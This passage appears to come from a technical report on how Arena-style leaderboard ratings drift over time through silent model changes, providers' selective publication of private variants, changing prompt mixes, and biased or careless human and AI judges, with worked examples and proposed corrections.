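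The effect of such changes on a rating depends on how many votes they touch. Suppose a model wins 64% of its votes and its fallback would win 55% against the same opponents. If the fallback answers 5% of requests, the listed score drops by about 3 points. If it answers 20%, which is conceivable on a coding leaderboard with a cautious classifier, the score drops by about 13. The hidden safeguard mattered a great deal to a few researchers, but even if it had turned a win into a loss every time, it would have lowered the score by less than 0.3 points, which is too little for any leaderboard to detect.

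A standard WHR fit would have linked the June votes to the July ones. Its prior allows a standard deviation of 16 points over the 19 days without access, so a moderate change would have been fitted as ordinary drift. Arena's reset treats the June votes as carrying no information about the July system. That is too strict if only a filter changed, because most requests still reached the same model. A reset keeps the old votes from distorting the new rating but widens its margin of error.

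### The customised Llama 4 Maverick

Sometimes one name covers two systems at once. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, while Arena listed a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Arena's statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), described the listed model as one Meta had customised to suit human preferences. Arena thought Meta should have made this clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version as a separate entry and changed its policy.

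No rating model that allows for change over time could have detected this problem, because the votes all concerned the customised version and so were consistent with each other. People who downloaded Maverick got the released version instead. Under Arena's current policy, a provider that wants a score at launch for an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

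### How often unchanged names change

The best-known early evidence of changing behaviour comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those versions were openly labelled as different, but more recent studies monitor endpoints whose names stay the same.

For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities of each model's possible first tokens (pieces of text) and compared each day's averages with the next day's. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which many users would expect to be the most stable. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. None of the companies they asked confirmed a specific change, though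 the host Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Chauvin and colleagues (2026) looked for model changes using only output text. They used prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change to the model changes which is more likely. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed and stayed changed for at least four days. In one case, which has a public explanation, the host Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, an entirely different model. The researchers chose cheap endpoints, so the rate may not apply to the expensive models at the top of a leaderboard.

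Stability also varies between hosts of the same model. In November 2025, Leshin, Shah and colleagues repeatedly sent a fixed set of prompts to several hosts of Kimi K2 (*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, 2026). They found no changes on the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, but almost every check of DeepInfra's endpoint indicated a change. A third host, Parasail, confirmed that a change they detected in December came from a switch of hardware provider after a machine failed.

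Numerical precision can also detectably change a model's answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (July 2026) compared pairs of hosts that declared different precisions for the same model. It used only the text of the answers to tell the hosts apart, and separated two hosts of a Qwen3 model perfectly but two hosts of DeepSeek V3.2 only moderately well (0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The hosts may have differed in other ways too, so precision may not be the whole cause. On the study's measure of how much the outputs shifted, a small change in temperature (the setting for randomness) scored 0.04, a change from minimum to high reasoning effort scored 0.14, and a different base model scored 0.53.

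Open weights alone don't keep a competitor fixed. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the tested Llama endpoints deviated from the reference weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that users have no reliable software method for detecting a substitution that a provider is determined to hide. An analyst who needs an anchor should run the model on controlled hardware or at least monitor the endpoint.

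These tests detect that something changed, but not whether the answers got better or worse. The log-probability method can pick up a single step of fine-tuning, which voters would almost certainly not notice. Votes can show whether the answers improved, but small changes take many votes to detect. To tell a 20-point change from chance, an analyst needs about 2,400 votes on each side of it, and for a 10-point change about 9,700. An analyst can therefore use monitoring to date a change and then use votes to estimate its size.

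### Private variants and selective publication

Providers also choose which version gets the public name. If a company tests many variants privately and publishes the one with the highest score, that score will be too high on average, because the top variant usually had some luck. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main site before Llama 4, or 43 including the vision leaderboard. Google had 10 private models between January and March 2025.

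The size of the effect depends on the number of variants and on how many votes each receives. With 1,000 votes per variant, each score has a standard deviation of 11 points due to chance. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so if 27 variants are equally good, the winner's score will be about 22 points too high on average.

| Equally good variants | Average excess at 1,000 votes each | Average excess at 3,000 votes each |
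|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

In practice the variants differ in quality, so choosing the highest-scoring one also produces a real gain. If the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant receives 1,000 votes, the winner scores about 46 points above the average variant, of which about 35 are real and 11 are luck.

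A simulation by Singh and colleagues produced larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that this choice determined the result. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives 14 points, so Arena's figure is much more plausible for the part of the gain that comes from luck.

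The researchers also tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 21 points, so the gap is well within chance, as Arena pointed out. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a provider allowed to keep the 1069 and discard the 1052 benefits from chance, and the published margin doesn't account for that choice. Two different candidates for Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, a gap slightly larger than chance would easily explain.

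Votes cast after the winner is chosen are not biased by that choice. If the 22-point excess comes from 1,000 private votes, another 2,000 votes reduce it to about 7 points. A score based only on the new votes would not include the excess.

For providers that had tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena initially planned to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Since September 2025 it has marked any score from private testing as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. The current policy doesn't set a specific number of votes. Arena still lets providers test several variants, subject to the site's capacity, and shares the results only with the provider. But once the test of a public model has begun, the provider can't stop it or keep the score off the leaderboard.

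### One entry per version or one curve per product

A leaderboard with one entry per version compares fixed systems, as a developer choosing between two dated snapshots needs to do. One curve per product instead tracks the service offered under a name, for example how good its answers were in March and whether they have improved since. That may matter more to someone who uses a chat app and never selects a version.

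When each version has its own entry, it starts without any votes, so the precision of its rating depends on how long the version lasts. If a product receives 12,000 votes a year, or 33 a day, in close contests against well-measured opponents, L is 16 days. A single WHR curve for the product, with Coulom's drift, is then about as precise as an average over twice that time, or 32 days of votes. Away from the ends of the record, its 95% margin is about 21 points, however often the product changes.

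| Updates | Margin with one entry per version | Margin of the WHR curve |
|---|---|---|
| None all year | ±6 points | ±21 points |
| Monthly | ±22 points | ±21 points |
| Weekly | ±45 points | ±21 points |

For versions that last a month or longer, separate entries lose almost no precision, since the curve gives older votes little weight. For weekly updates the curve looks much better, but its margin depends on the random walk being correct. Around a sudden jump, the curve can be wrong by up to half the jump's size.

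A compromise is to give each version its own rating but expect it to be close to its predecessor's. How much this helps depends on how much updates usually change the rating. If the changes have a standard deviation of 50 points and the predecessor's rating is well known, the margin for a weekly version shrinks only from 45 points to 41. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it shrinks to 30.

Splitting can also go too far. Two effort levels, three hosts and two precisions make 12 competitors out of one set of weights. If they share the votes equally, each rating's margin of error is about three and a half times as wide as it would be for a single entry. Pooling variants makes sense when monitoring finds no difference between them, or one too small to matter for the ranking, and splitting them makes sense when a provider announces a change that could affect many answers.

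If the site stores the exact version, host, settings and date with every vote, an analyst can later build a product's history from whichever version its name pointed to on each day. Votes stored with only the product's name can't be split into ratings for separate versions unless someone else knows when the system changed.

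## Changing prompts

A frozen model's rating can change when visitors' requests change, even if the site records the exact version, host and settings behind every vote. A model that writes good letters may write poor code. A single rating averages over whatever requests people sent, so it describes the model's performance on that particular mix of prompts.

### How a new mix looks like a decline

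Suppose A beats B on 70% of chat requests and on 40% of coding requests. If 80% of requests are chat and the rest are coding, A wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64% of the votes and leads by 100 rating points. With an even mix, A wins 55% and leads by 35.

| Share of coding requests | A's win rate | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 147 points |
| 20% | 64% | 100 points |
| 30% | 61% | 78 points |
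| 50% | 55% | 35 points |
| 100% | 40% | −70 points |

If coding grows from 20% to 50% of requests over a year, WHR shows A declining relative to B even though neither model has changed. If B's rating is fixed as an anchor and there are plenty of votes, A's curve falls by 65 points. If neither rating is fixed, the random-walk prior splits the change, so A falls by about 33 points and B rises by about 33.

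Mixing requests also distorts the size of the gaps between ratings. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen et al., 2025) points out that win rates averaged over many prompts do not follow a simple logistic curve, even if the curve is exact for each prompt. Suppose A leads B by 300 points and B leads C by 300 on half of the requests, while all three are level on the other half. Across all requests, A beats B 67% of the time, a lead of 127 points, and B beats C by the same margin. Under Bradley-Terry, these leads should add up to a 253-point lead for A over C, but A beats C only 73% of the time, a lead of 177. If the requests on which the models are level became rarer, every gap would widen, and strong models would seem to improve while weak ones seemed to decline.

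### What the opponents' results can show

The ratings of A's opponents cannot correct the false decline. Let h be the effect of the new requests that all models share, and b the extra effect on one model. The gap between A and B is then

(r_A + h + b_A) − (r_B + h + b_B) = (r_A − r_B) + (b_A − b_B)

The h term cancels because it shifts all models equally. The b terms remain, and they affect the gap exactly as a real change in r would. A Bradley-Terry fit cannot separate the b terms from a change in r because, as Huang and colleagues note, it uses no information about the prompts' content.

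Adding opponents doesn't help distinguish a change in prompts from a change in the models. Suppose C has the same strengths as A, and D the same as B. As the share of coding prompts grows, A and C win less often against B and D, while A and C remain evenly matched, as do B and D. The votes would look the same if the developers of A and C had both weakened their models. Comparing predicted and actual wins for each pair within one week can expose a false decline caused by a change of opponents, but it would find little wrong here because all the pairs face the same mix of prompts that week.

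Frozen model versions give a partial test for changing prompts. If A and B are both frozen and the gap between them changes, the cause must be the requests, the voters or the site. If only B is known to be frozen, the fit attributes the whole change to A. The gap between two frozen models with the same strengths, such as A and C, would not change when the prompts shift, so the models used as anchors should differ in what they do well.

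*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) followed 2,231 pairs of fixed model versions on Arena. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner averaged 66.5% and showed no trend. The 95% interval for the total change was ±1.9 percentage points, or about ±15 rating points. Changes in requests therefore did little to widen or narrow the average gap in those months. But shifts like the one between A and B help the stronger model in some pairs and the weaker one in others, so they can cancel out in the average. The share did fall in 2023, at one point by 9.4 percentage points, though this was based on few votes and a small set of early models.

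### How Arena's requests have changed

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* compares prompts from before and after mid-April 2025. Coding and "hard" prompts became more common, while maths, creative writing and instruction-following prompts became less common. In the later data, 37% of prompts counted as hard and 26% involved code.

Some of this movement came from a change in how prompts were labelled. LMArena attributes most of the fall in instruction-following prompts to a new AI labeller that applied the category more strictly. In LMArena's test, 57% of the prompts that the old labeller put in this category belonged there, and it found 89% of those that did. The new labeller's figures were 89% and 70%. The old labeller must therefore have put about twice as many of the same prompts in the category than the new one did. By the same calculation, the new labeller marked about 20%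 more prompts as hard than the old one, so the change of labeller may also explain part of the rise in hard prompts.

A redesign of the site in May 2025 also changed the prompts that models received. Visitors could continue a conversation after voting, and two newly drawn models received the earlier winning answer as context. About 30% of votes came from these follow-ups. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The Gemini scores fell less when the earlier answer came from another Gemini model, so the context seems to have affected the scores.

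Arena's changelog records several later changes, including a July 2025 filter on repeated prompts that removed about a tenth of the votes. That is enough to move a rating. If A and B were level on the removed votes and A had won 64% of all votes, the filter would raise A's lead from 100 points to 112. Applying such a filter only to new votes creates a jump in the curve, while applying it to the whole record changes the curve's level without adding false movement.

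In late summer 2025, Google's image model nano-banana drew new visitors to Arena, and some of them requested pictures from models that could only produce text. Arena filtered these requests out of the vision leaderboard on 2 September and the text leaderboard on 8 September.

On 5 November 2025, Arena introduced a separate expert leaderboard based on the 5.5% of prompts that require the deepest reasoning and the most specific knowledge. It did not change the mix of prompts in the overall ranking.

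Adding votes from ongoing chats on 12 May 2026 did change the overall mix of prompts. According to the changelog, requests in these chats included earlier conversation, tended to be longer and harder, and more often involved coding or detailed instructions. Beyond its two bias corrections, Arena announced no adjustment for the different requests. In the example above, each shift of ten percentage points from chat to coding lowers A's rating by about 22 points.

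Requests change outside Arena too. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studied English prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average on a measure of overlap, and prompts from different regions scored only 0.05, where a lower score means a bigger difference. New visitors from another country could therefore change a site's mix of prompts more than months of drift among its existing users.

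The researchers also trained small models on these prompts and had GPT-4o judge the answers. A model trained on the first four months of prompts lost 53% of its comparisons in a later month, and tied 15%, against one trained on all the prompts up to then. The models were small and trained on a narrow set of requests, so this is weak evidence of how far a large general model's rating would move.

### How much rankings differ by task and user

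How far a change in the mix of prompts can move a rating depends on how much the models' strengths differ by topic. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and software. The researchers ranked the models by win rate within each of 53 mid-level topics and compared each ranking with the overall one.

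| Topic | Rank correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | above 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web front ends | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall and first in maths, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. Chance lowers all these correlations, especially for topics with few votes, but it is very unlikely to explain MiniMax-M1's record in maths.

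Some prompts barely distinguish between models. The data included more than 1,000 bare greetings such as "hi there", and voters still named a winner in 79% of those battles. If they chose at random, these votes would shrink a 100-point rating gap by less than one point, because greetings were under 1% of the votes.

A modest change in the mix of prompts can reverse the order of models at the top of the table. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports that on 1 December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had 1460 points overall and Grok 4.1 had 1465. On expert prompts, Opus had 1545 and Grok had 1440. The Bradley-Terry formula gives Opus a 49% chance of beating Grok on the overall mix and a 65% chance on expert prompts. If expert prompts rose from 5.5% of the mix to 20%, Opus would go from 5 points behind to about 11 ahead.

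Preferences also differ between user groups. In Prolific's *HUMAINE*, more than 20,000 people in the United States and Britain compared 27 models on topics they chose. Preferences differed most by age, moderately by ethnic group and little by political affiliation, but the differences did not fundamentally change the top of the ranking. Older and younger people may want different things from the same answer, or they may ask different questions. Scale Labs found that people in different professions use language models differently, so a change in a site's visitors can also change the prompts it receives.

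### Separate ratings by category

One remedy is to fit a separate rating for each kind of request. In the example, A would lead by 147 points on chat and trail by 70 on coding in every period. Separate ratings require a label for every prompt and enough votes in every category.

Frick and colleagues give the example of SQL, a language for querying databases, which accounts for 0.6% of Arena's prompts. They estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, so Arena would have to collect around a million votes in total, which would take months. A rating curve also needs enough votes in each period. A model with 1,000 votes a month would have about six on SQL, so its SQL rating for that month would have a standard error of about 140 points. Methods such as Polyrating need fewer votes because they combine a shared rating with an adjustment for each task.

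Prompts can also change within a category. If coding requests shift from short scripts to whole applications, a model's coding curve can show the same false decline as its overall curve. In February 2026, Arena split its web-development leaderboard into single-page and multi-file projects. That June, after analysing more than 250,000 prompts, Arena added more categories because the aggregate rankings hid important differences.

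A category also needs the same definition throughout the record. When Arena tightened its definition of coding in October 2025 to exclude text that merely resembled code, it relabelled the old prompts too. Otherwise, the new definition could have made the models appear to change.

### Ratings predicted from the prompt

Frick and colleagues replace fixed categories with a language model that takes a prompt and predicts every competitor's rating on it. They start with an existing model and replace the layer that produces text with one that outputs a number for each competitor. Training works like an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, except that the ratings can depend on the prompt. The model applies what it learns from one prompt to similar ones, so a rare kind of request does not need thousands of votes of its own.

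The training data had up to 1.5 million votes on 130 competitors. On 41,507 votes held back for testing, the prompt-based ratings had a lower log loss than a single leaderboard. The improvement was several times the leaderboard's own improvement over guessing.

In January 2025 the researchers also tested the predictions on the live site by sending each request to whichever of 34 models had the highest predicted rating. The best of four versions of this router scored 1389 points, against 1364 for the strongest single model it could choose. Reporting the best of four slightly overstates the gain, but all four versions beat that model. Since the router could use only those models' answers, its gain suggests that the models' relative strengths differ between prompts and that these differences are partly predictable. Arena released its own router, Max, in February 2026.

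The same predictions can give a rating for any chosen mix. If q(z) is the share of prompt z in the mix, and θ_A(z) and θ_B(z) are the two predicted ratings on it, then

P(A beats B) = Σ q(z) / (1 + e^−(θ_A(z) − θ_B(z)))

The ratings come from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these averaged probabilities. Averaging the rating gaps instead would give a different result. In the chat and coding example, averaging the win rates first gives A a lead of 35 points, as real votes would, while averaging the two rating gaps equally gives 38. In tests on maths and Chinese-language prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to bring the combined ratings close to those from a conventional fit.

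The method has no term for time, so it assumes that each competitor's strength on a given prompt stays the same. A new competitor has no predicted ratings until people have voted on its answers. The method must also extrapolate to new kinds of request. On LiveBench, a test of 1,000 questions with checkable answers, the largest version of the router scored 59.3, more than any single model available to it. This is evidence that the router can pick a good model for unfamiliar questions, but not that the predicted gaps between models' ratings are the right size.

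### Reweighting every period to one mix

The third remedy keeps one rating per model but holds the influence of each kind of request constant across periods. The analyst chooses a target mix and multiplies each vote's weight by its category's target share divided by that category's actual share. Suppose the target is 80% chat and a month's votes are half chat and half coding. Each chat vote then counts as 1.6 votes and each coding vote as 0.4. A's weighted win rate is again 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%, so the false decline disappears.

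Uneven weights make the ratings less precise. The table shows roughly how many evenly weighted votes would give the same precision as 1,000 reweighted votes if the target is 20% coding.

| Actual share of coding | Weight of each coding vote | Value of 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 735 |
| 20% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 4 | 679 |
| 1% | 20 | 215 |
| 0% | undefined | none |

Correcting the overall shares is not enough if some pairs of models meet mostly on chat and others mostly on coding, so ideally each pair's votes should match the target mix. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) matched the mix for pairs of related models on Arena, whose results were more one-sided than the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. For two versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times the predicted size. Giving these pairs the same request mix as unrelated pairs left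 the figure at 1.37, so the measured differences in requests were not the cause. Letting scores vary across 20 topics did not remove the effect either, but Bakshi and colleagues caution that such coarse topics cannot capture all the variation between prompts.

Choosing the target mix also means choosing whose needs the rating should reflect. Prolific reweights its participants to match census data, which makes the results more representative of the population than the votes of whoever visits a website. Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets users set the weights themselves, so a tutoring company, for example, could leave out programming and give more weight to school subjects. Ratings along a curve are comparable over time only if the weights stay the same.

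Reweighting cannot correct for new kinds of request. If nobody asked models to build whole applications in 2023, there are no votes on such requests from that year to reweight. The analyst can leave these requests out, but the rating then describes a shrinking part of what people do with the models. Including them from the date they appear keeps the rating current but again lets changes in the prompts move it. Publishing both versions for a few months would show how much of a change in rating comes from the new requests.

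Frozen model versions offer a better comparison if they still run. Voters can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 one on today's requests, which shows how well the old model handles work that nobody gave it at the time. New models can also answer a stored set of old prompts, though someone other than the original visitor would usually have to judge the new answers. Ordinary Arena votes provide little of this overlap in prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a catalogue page for the vote data, reports that the same prompt almost never recurs with a different pair of models.

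Developers can also tune their models to a fixed set of prompts. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from the site's prompts. They estimate a relative gain of 112% on ArenaHard, with limited benefit on other tasks. Keeping the set private would reduce this problem, but a provider that hosts its own model sees every prompt the site sends to it.

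## Inconsistent and biased judges

Ratings can change even when the models and requests stay the same, because votes also depend on the judge. Some judges barely read the answers, some favour whichever answer comes first, and careful judges can want different things from an answer. The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the judge, so all these effects end up in the models' ratings.

### Random votes

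Suppose careful voters prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. The product rule then implies that they prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. If half of all votes are coin flips, A's win rate against B drops to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%, and the other rates drop in the same way.

| Pair | Careful votes only | Half the votes random | Apparent lead with random votes |
|---|---|---|---|
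| A over B | 90% | 70% | 147 points |
| B over C | 90% | 70% | 147 points |
| A over C | 98.8% | 74.4% | 185 points |

Under Bradley-Terry, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C 84.5% of the time, a lead of 294 points. The direct comparison gives a lead of only 185 points. More votes would narrow the error bars but would not remove this mismatch.

Random votes make ratings less precise and also distort the scale. They shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones, because a model that wins every careful vote still loses half of the random ones. If half the votes are random, no win rate can exceed 75%, so no direct comparison can show a lead of more than 191 points.

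| True lead | Apparent lead, 10% of votes random | Apparent lead, 50% of votes random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 90 | 49 |
| 200 points | 176 | 92 |
| 400 points | 327 | 151 |
| 800 points | 481 | 186 |

An analyst could add the random share to the model as another unknown and estimate it from how far the rating gaps fall short of adding up. In the earlier example of three models with win rates of 64%, 64% and 70%, a random share of 56% would explain the results exactly, with true leads of 259 points between neighbours instead of 100. But a wrong link function or a mixture of prompts can produce the same shortfall, which would then be wrongly attributed to random voting.

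If the share of random votes changes over time, the ratings move even when the models haven't changed. Suppose A's true lead over B stays at 100 points while the share of random votes rises from 10% to 30% when a new crowd of visitors arrives. The apparent lead falls from 90 points to 69, so WHR shows the two models converging. If voters later become more careful, the apparent lead grows again.

One frozen anchor cannot correct for a change in the share of informative votes, because it fixes the zero of the scale but not the size of a point. Two frozen versions of clearly different strength can reveal such a change, since the gap between their ratings should stay constant as long as the requests do. The gaps between the fixed pairs of models that Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed on Arena showed no trend in 2024. Unless something else offset the change, the share of informative votes cannot have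 moved by more than about 12% of its level.

### Position and company

Some judges favour the answer they see first. If a site randomises the order, this bias helps each model as often as it hurts it. *OSCAR*, a paper on AI judges by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), shows that the bias still shrinks the gaps between ratings. Let D be the share of choices for the first answer minus the share for the second when both are equally good. For models of similar quality, a fit that ignores position multiplies these gaps by about 1 − D².

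A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so the factor is 0.36. A true lead of 100 points then appears as 37. When such a judge sees the same two answers in both orders, it usually picks whichever comes first, so each model gets one win. Evaluators often show both orders and average the verdicts, which removes the advantage of going first but still leaves the measured lead too small.

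*OSCAR* tests the formula on published judgments by 18 AI judges. For the 15 judges where the comparison was possible, observed and predicted shrinkage correlated at 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Adding a position term for each judge reduced log loss on new prompts by 14% to 23% across four data sets. On MT-Bench, the position term moved GPT-4 from second place to first, which matched the ranking from human votes.

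Arena has found a position bias among human voters. In the votes from one-model chats that it converts into battles, Arena found a bias towards the model on the left and another towards models from the same company as the earlier answers in the chat. When it began counting these votes in May 2026, it added a regression term for each bias on four of its leaderboards. With a company term, the log-odds that A wins can be written as

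r_A − r_B + b × x

where x is 1 if only A comes from the company behind the earlier answers, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The regression estimates b together with the ratings.

Leaving out such a term can distort a model's rating curve when the share of votes affected by the company advantage changes. Suppose the advantage adds 40 points in 10% of a model's votes, which makes its rating about 4 points too high. If the share grows to 30%, the rating will be about 12 points too high, and the model will appear to have improved by 8 points. Arena treats the advantage as a bias, but a model may also be better at continuing a conversation that a related model began.

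An AI judge may likewise favour models from its own company, and a regression cannot always separate this bias from quality. *OSCAR* gives an example in which two companies each supply one model and one judge, and both judges split their votes evenly between the two models. The models may be equally good, or one may be 174 points better if its own company's judge marks it down by that much and the other judge favours its own company's model by the same amount. A judge from a third company, with no model in the comparison, can help to distinguish the two cases.

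### Length and formatting

Style correction also adds terms to the regression, one for each measurable feature of the answers:

log-odds that A wins = r_A − r_B + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …

Each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the amount of bold text, and each g is the effect of that feature on votes. The regression can estimate these effects because a model's answers vary in these features. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than its opponent's, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. Suppose A leads B by 100 points without the correction, A's answers are usually longer, and the extra length accounts for 30 of those points. A's corrected lead is then about 70.

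*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applies this method to Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare AI models, using 137,293 French-language votes in which the visitor chose a winner. It reports one set of results with only formatting terms and another that adds length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, based on slightly fewer votes. The table converts the paper's main results into rating points for an answer with one standard deviation more of a feature than its opponent.

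| Feature | Formatting terms only | All terms |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 30 points | 18 points |
| Headers | 15 | 11 |
| Lists | 11 | 3 |
| Emoji | 6 | 6 |
| Length | not included | 14 |
| Varied vocabulary | not included | 27 |

The effects of bold text, headers and lists shrink in the second column because long answers also tend to have more formatting. The votes are not enough to fully separate the effects of these features, and the 3-point effect of lists could be due to chance. The estimate for vocabulary is steadier because the vocabulary measure is nearly unrelated to length.

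The full correction moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, dropped 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's own leaderboard uses a simpler correction by default. In July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Whether these corrections remove a bias depends on why people prefer formatted or longer answers. Bold text may win votes from people who only skim. But headings and lists can make an answer easier to use, and a longer answer may be more complete. In those cases, the corrections remove some of the real difference in quality. Zilinskas and colleagues found some support for both explanations. Code blocks were associated with more wins on coding requests and fewer on writing tasks, as expected if voters reward useful formatting. The effect of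 bold text was about 75% smaller in conversations with several turns, perhaps because it matters less to people who read closely. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so single-turn and multi-turn conversations may differ in other ways.

Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the rankings, with and without the formatting correction, against seven capability benchmarks. The correction slightly lowered the rank correlation with all seven, though each difference was small enough to be due to chance. For the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703. These results give no reason to treat the corrected ranking as closer to capability. An experiment that changed only the presentation of an answer could separate bias from quality. Until such an experiment is done, they recommend publishing both rankings.

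Voters' taste in style can also change over time, and a correction that assumes a constant effect does not account for this. Suppose a model uses more bold text than its rivals, and the bold text adds 30 points to its rating one year and nothing the next. The uncorrected curve falls by 30 points. A constant term estimated from both years subtracts about 15 points throughout, so the corrected curve still falls by 30. The correction works only if the effect of style can vary with the date.

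### Judges who differ in reliability

Careless voting and position bias both make a judge's votes depend less on quality. If the record shows who cast each vote, an analyst can estimate the strength of this dependence for each judge. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, give every judge k a sensitivity s_k:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s_k(r_A − r_B)))

A judge with high sensitivity usually picks the stronger model even when the gap is small. A judge with zero sensitivity votes at random, and one with negative sensitivity tends to pick the weaker model. If the random votes in the first example all came from judges who always vote at random, those judges would have zero sensitivity, and the other votes would give the correct gaps of 382 points.

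*am-ELO* predicted real Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 only slightly better than an ordinary fit. It scored 0.758 at ranking winners above losers, against 0.750 for the ordinary fit, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each score had a margin of about 0.007. The method did better in simulations where some voters answered randomly or reversed their choices. Its rankings were about 30% as inconsistent as those from the other methods, and it correctly identified about 90% of the altered voters.

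The method needs many votes from each person, which most sites do not get. The Chatbot Arena data came from 13,000 IP addresses, but only 42 voters cast at least 50 votes. Those 42 supplied 4,321 of the 33,000 votes, so the method left out about 87% of the votes.

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to panels of AI judges. AI judges can cast as many votes as the analyst pays for, but in the paper's simulations, an ordinary fit that pooled unequal judges became "more confidently wrong" as votes accumulated, because its error bars narrowed around biased ratings. With ten AI judges on Chatbot Arena conversations, giving each judge its own sensitivity raised the rank correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, though GPT-4's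 lead over Claude v1 was far smaller than the margin of error. *Who can we trust?* (2026) extends the method by giving each judge a separate sensitivity for each aspect of quality it assesses.

A judge can have a low estimated sensitivity even if it is able to recognise quality. *OSCAR* reanalysed the judgments released by Xu, Tan and colleagues and found that position bias explained many of the low estimates. When the fit included position, the estimated sensitivity of Llama 4 Scout rose from 0.36 to 0.67. The correction did not help with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which chose the first answer in more than 99% of comparisons shown in both orders.

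Giving each judge its own sensitivity also leaves the size of a rating point undefined. Doubling every rating and halving every sensitivity gives the same predictions, so the analyst must choose a unit. Xu, Tan and colleagues set the geometric mean of the sensitivities to one. Suppose two judges both have a sensitivity of 1, and a judge with a sensitivity of 4 replaces one of them. Under that rule, a gap of 100 points becomes 200 although no model has changed. Fixing the sensitivity of one reference judge avoids this, as long as that judge stays the same.

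Judge sensitivities cannot represent disagreement about what makes an answer better. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a coding expert and two generalists compare two answers. Answer A is correct but terse, while B is polished but contains a fatal bug. The expert prefers A 62% of the time, and the generalists prefer B 85% of the time. If the judges' votes are pooled equally, A gets only 31% of them, and collecting more votes makes that result more certain. The paper instead estimates a consensus rating for each model, each judge's sensitivity to the consensus, and a separate pattern of disagreement.

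The pooled result is correct for this panel, but it depends on the mix of judges. If experts cast two-thirds of the votes instead of one-third, A's win rate would rise from 31% to 46%. WHR would show A gaining about 117 points on B, even though the answers and every judge's taste had stayed the same.

### When a new AI judge takes over

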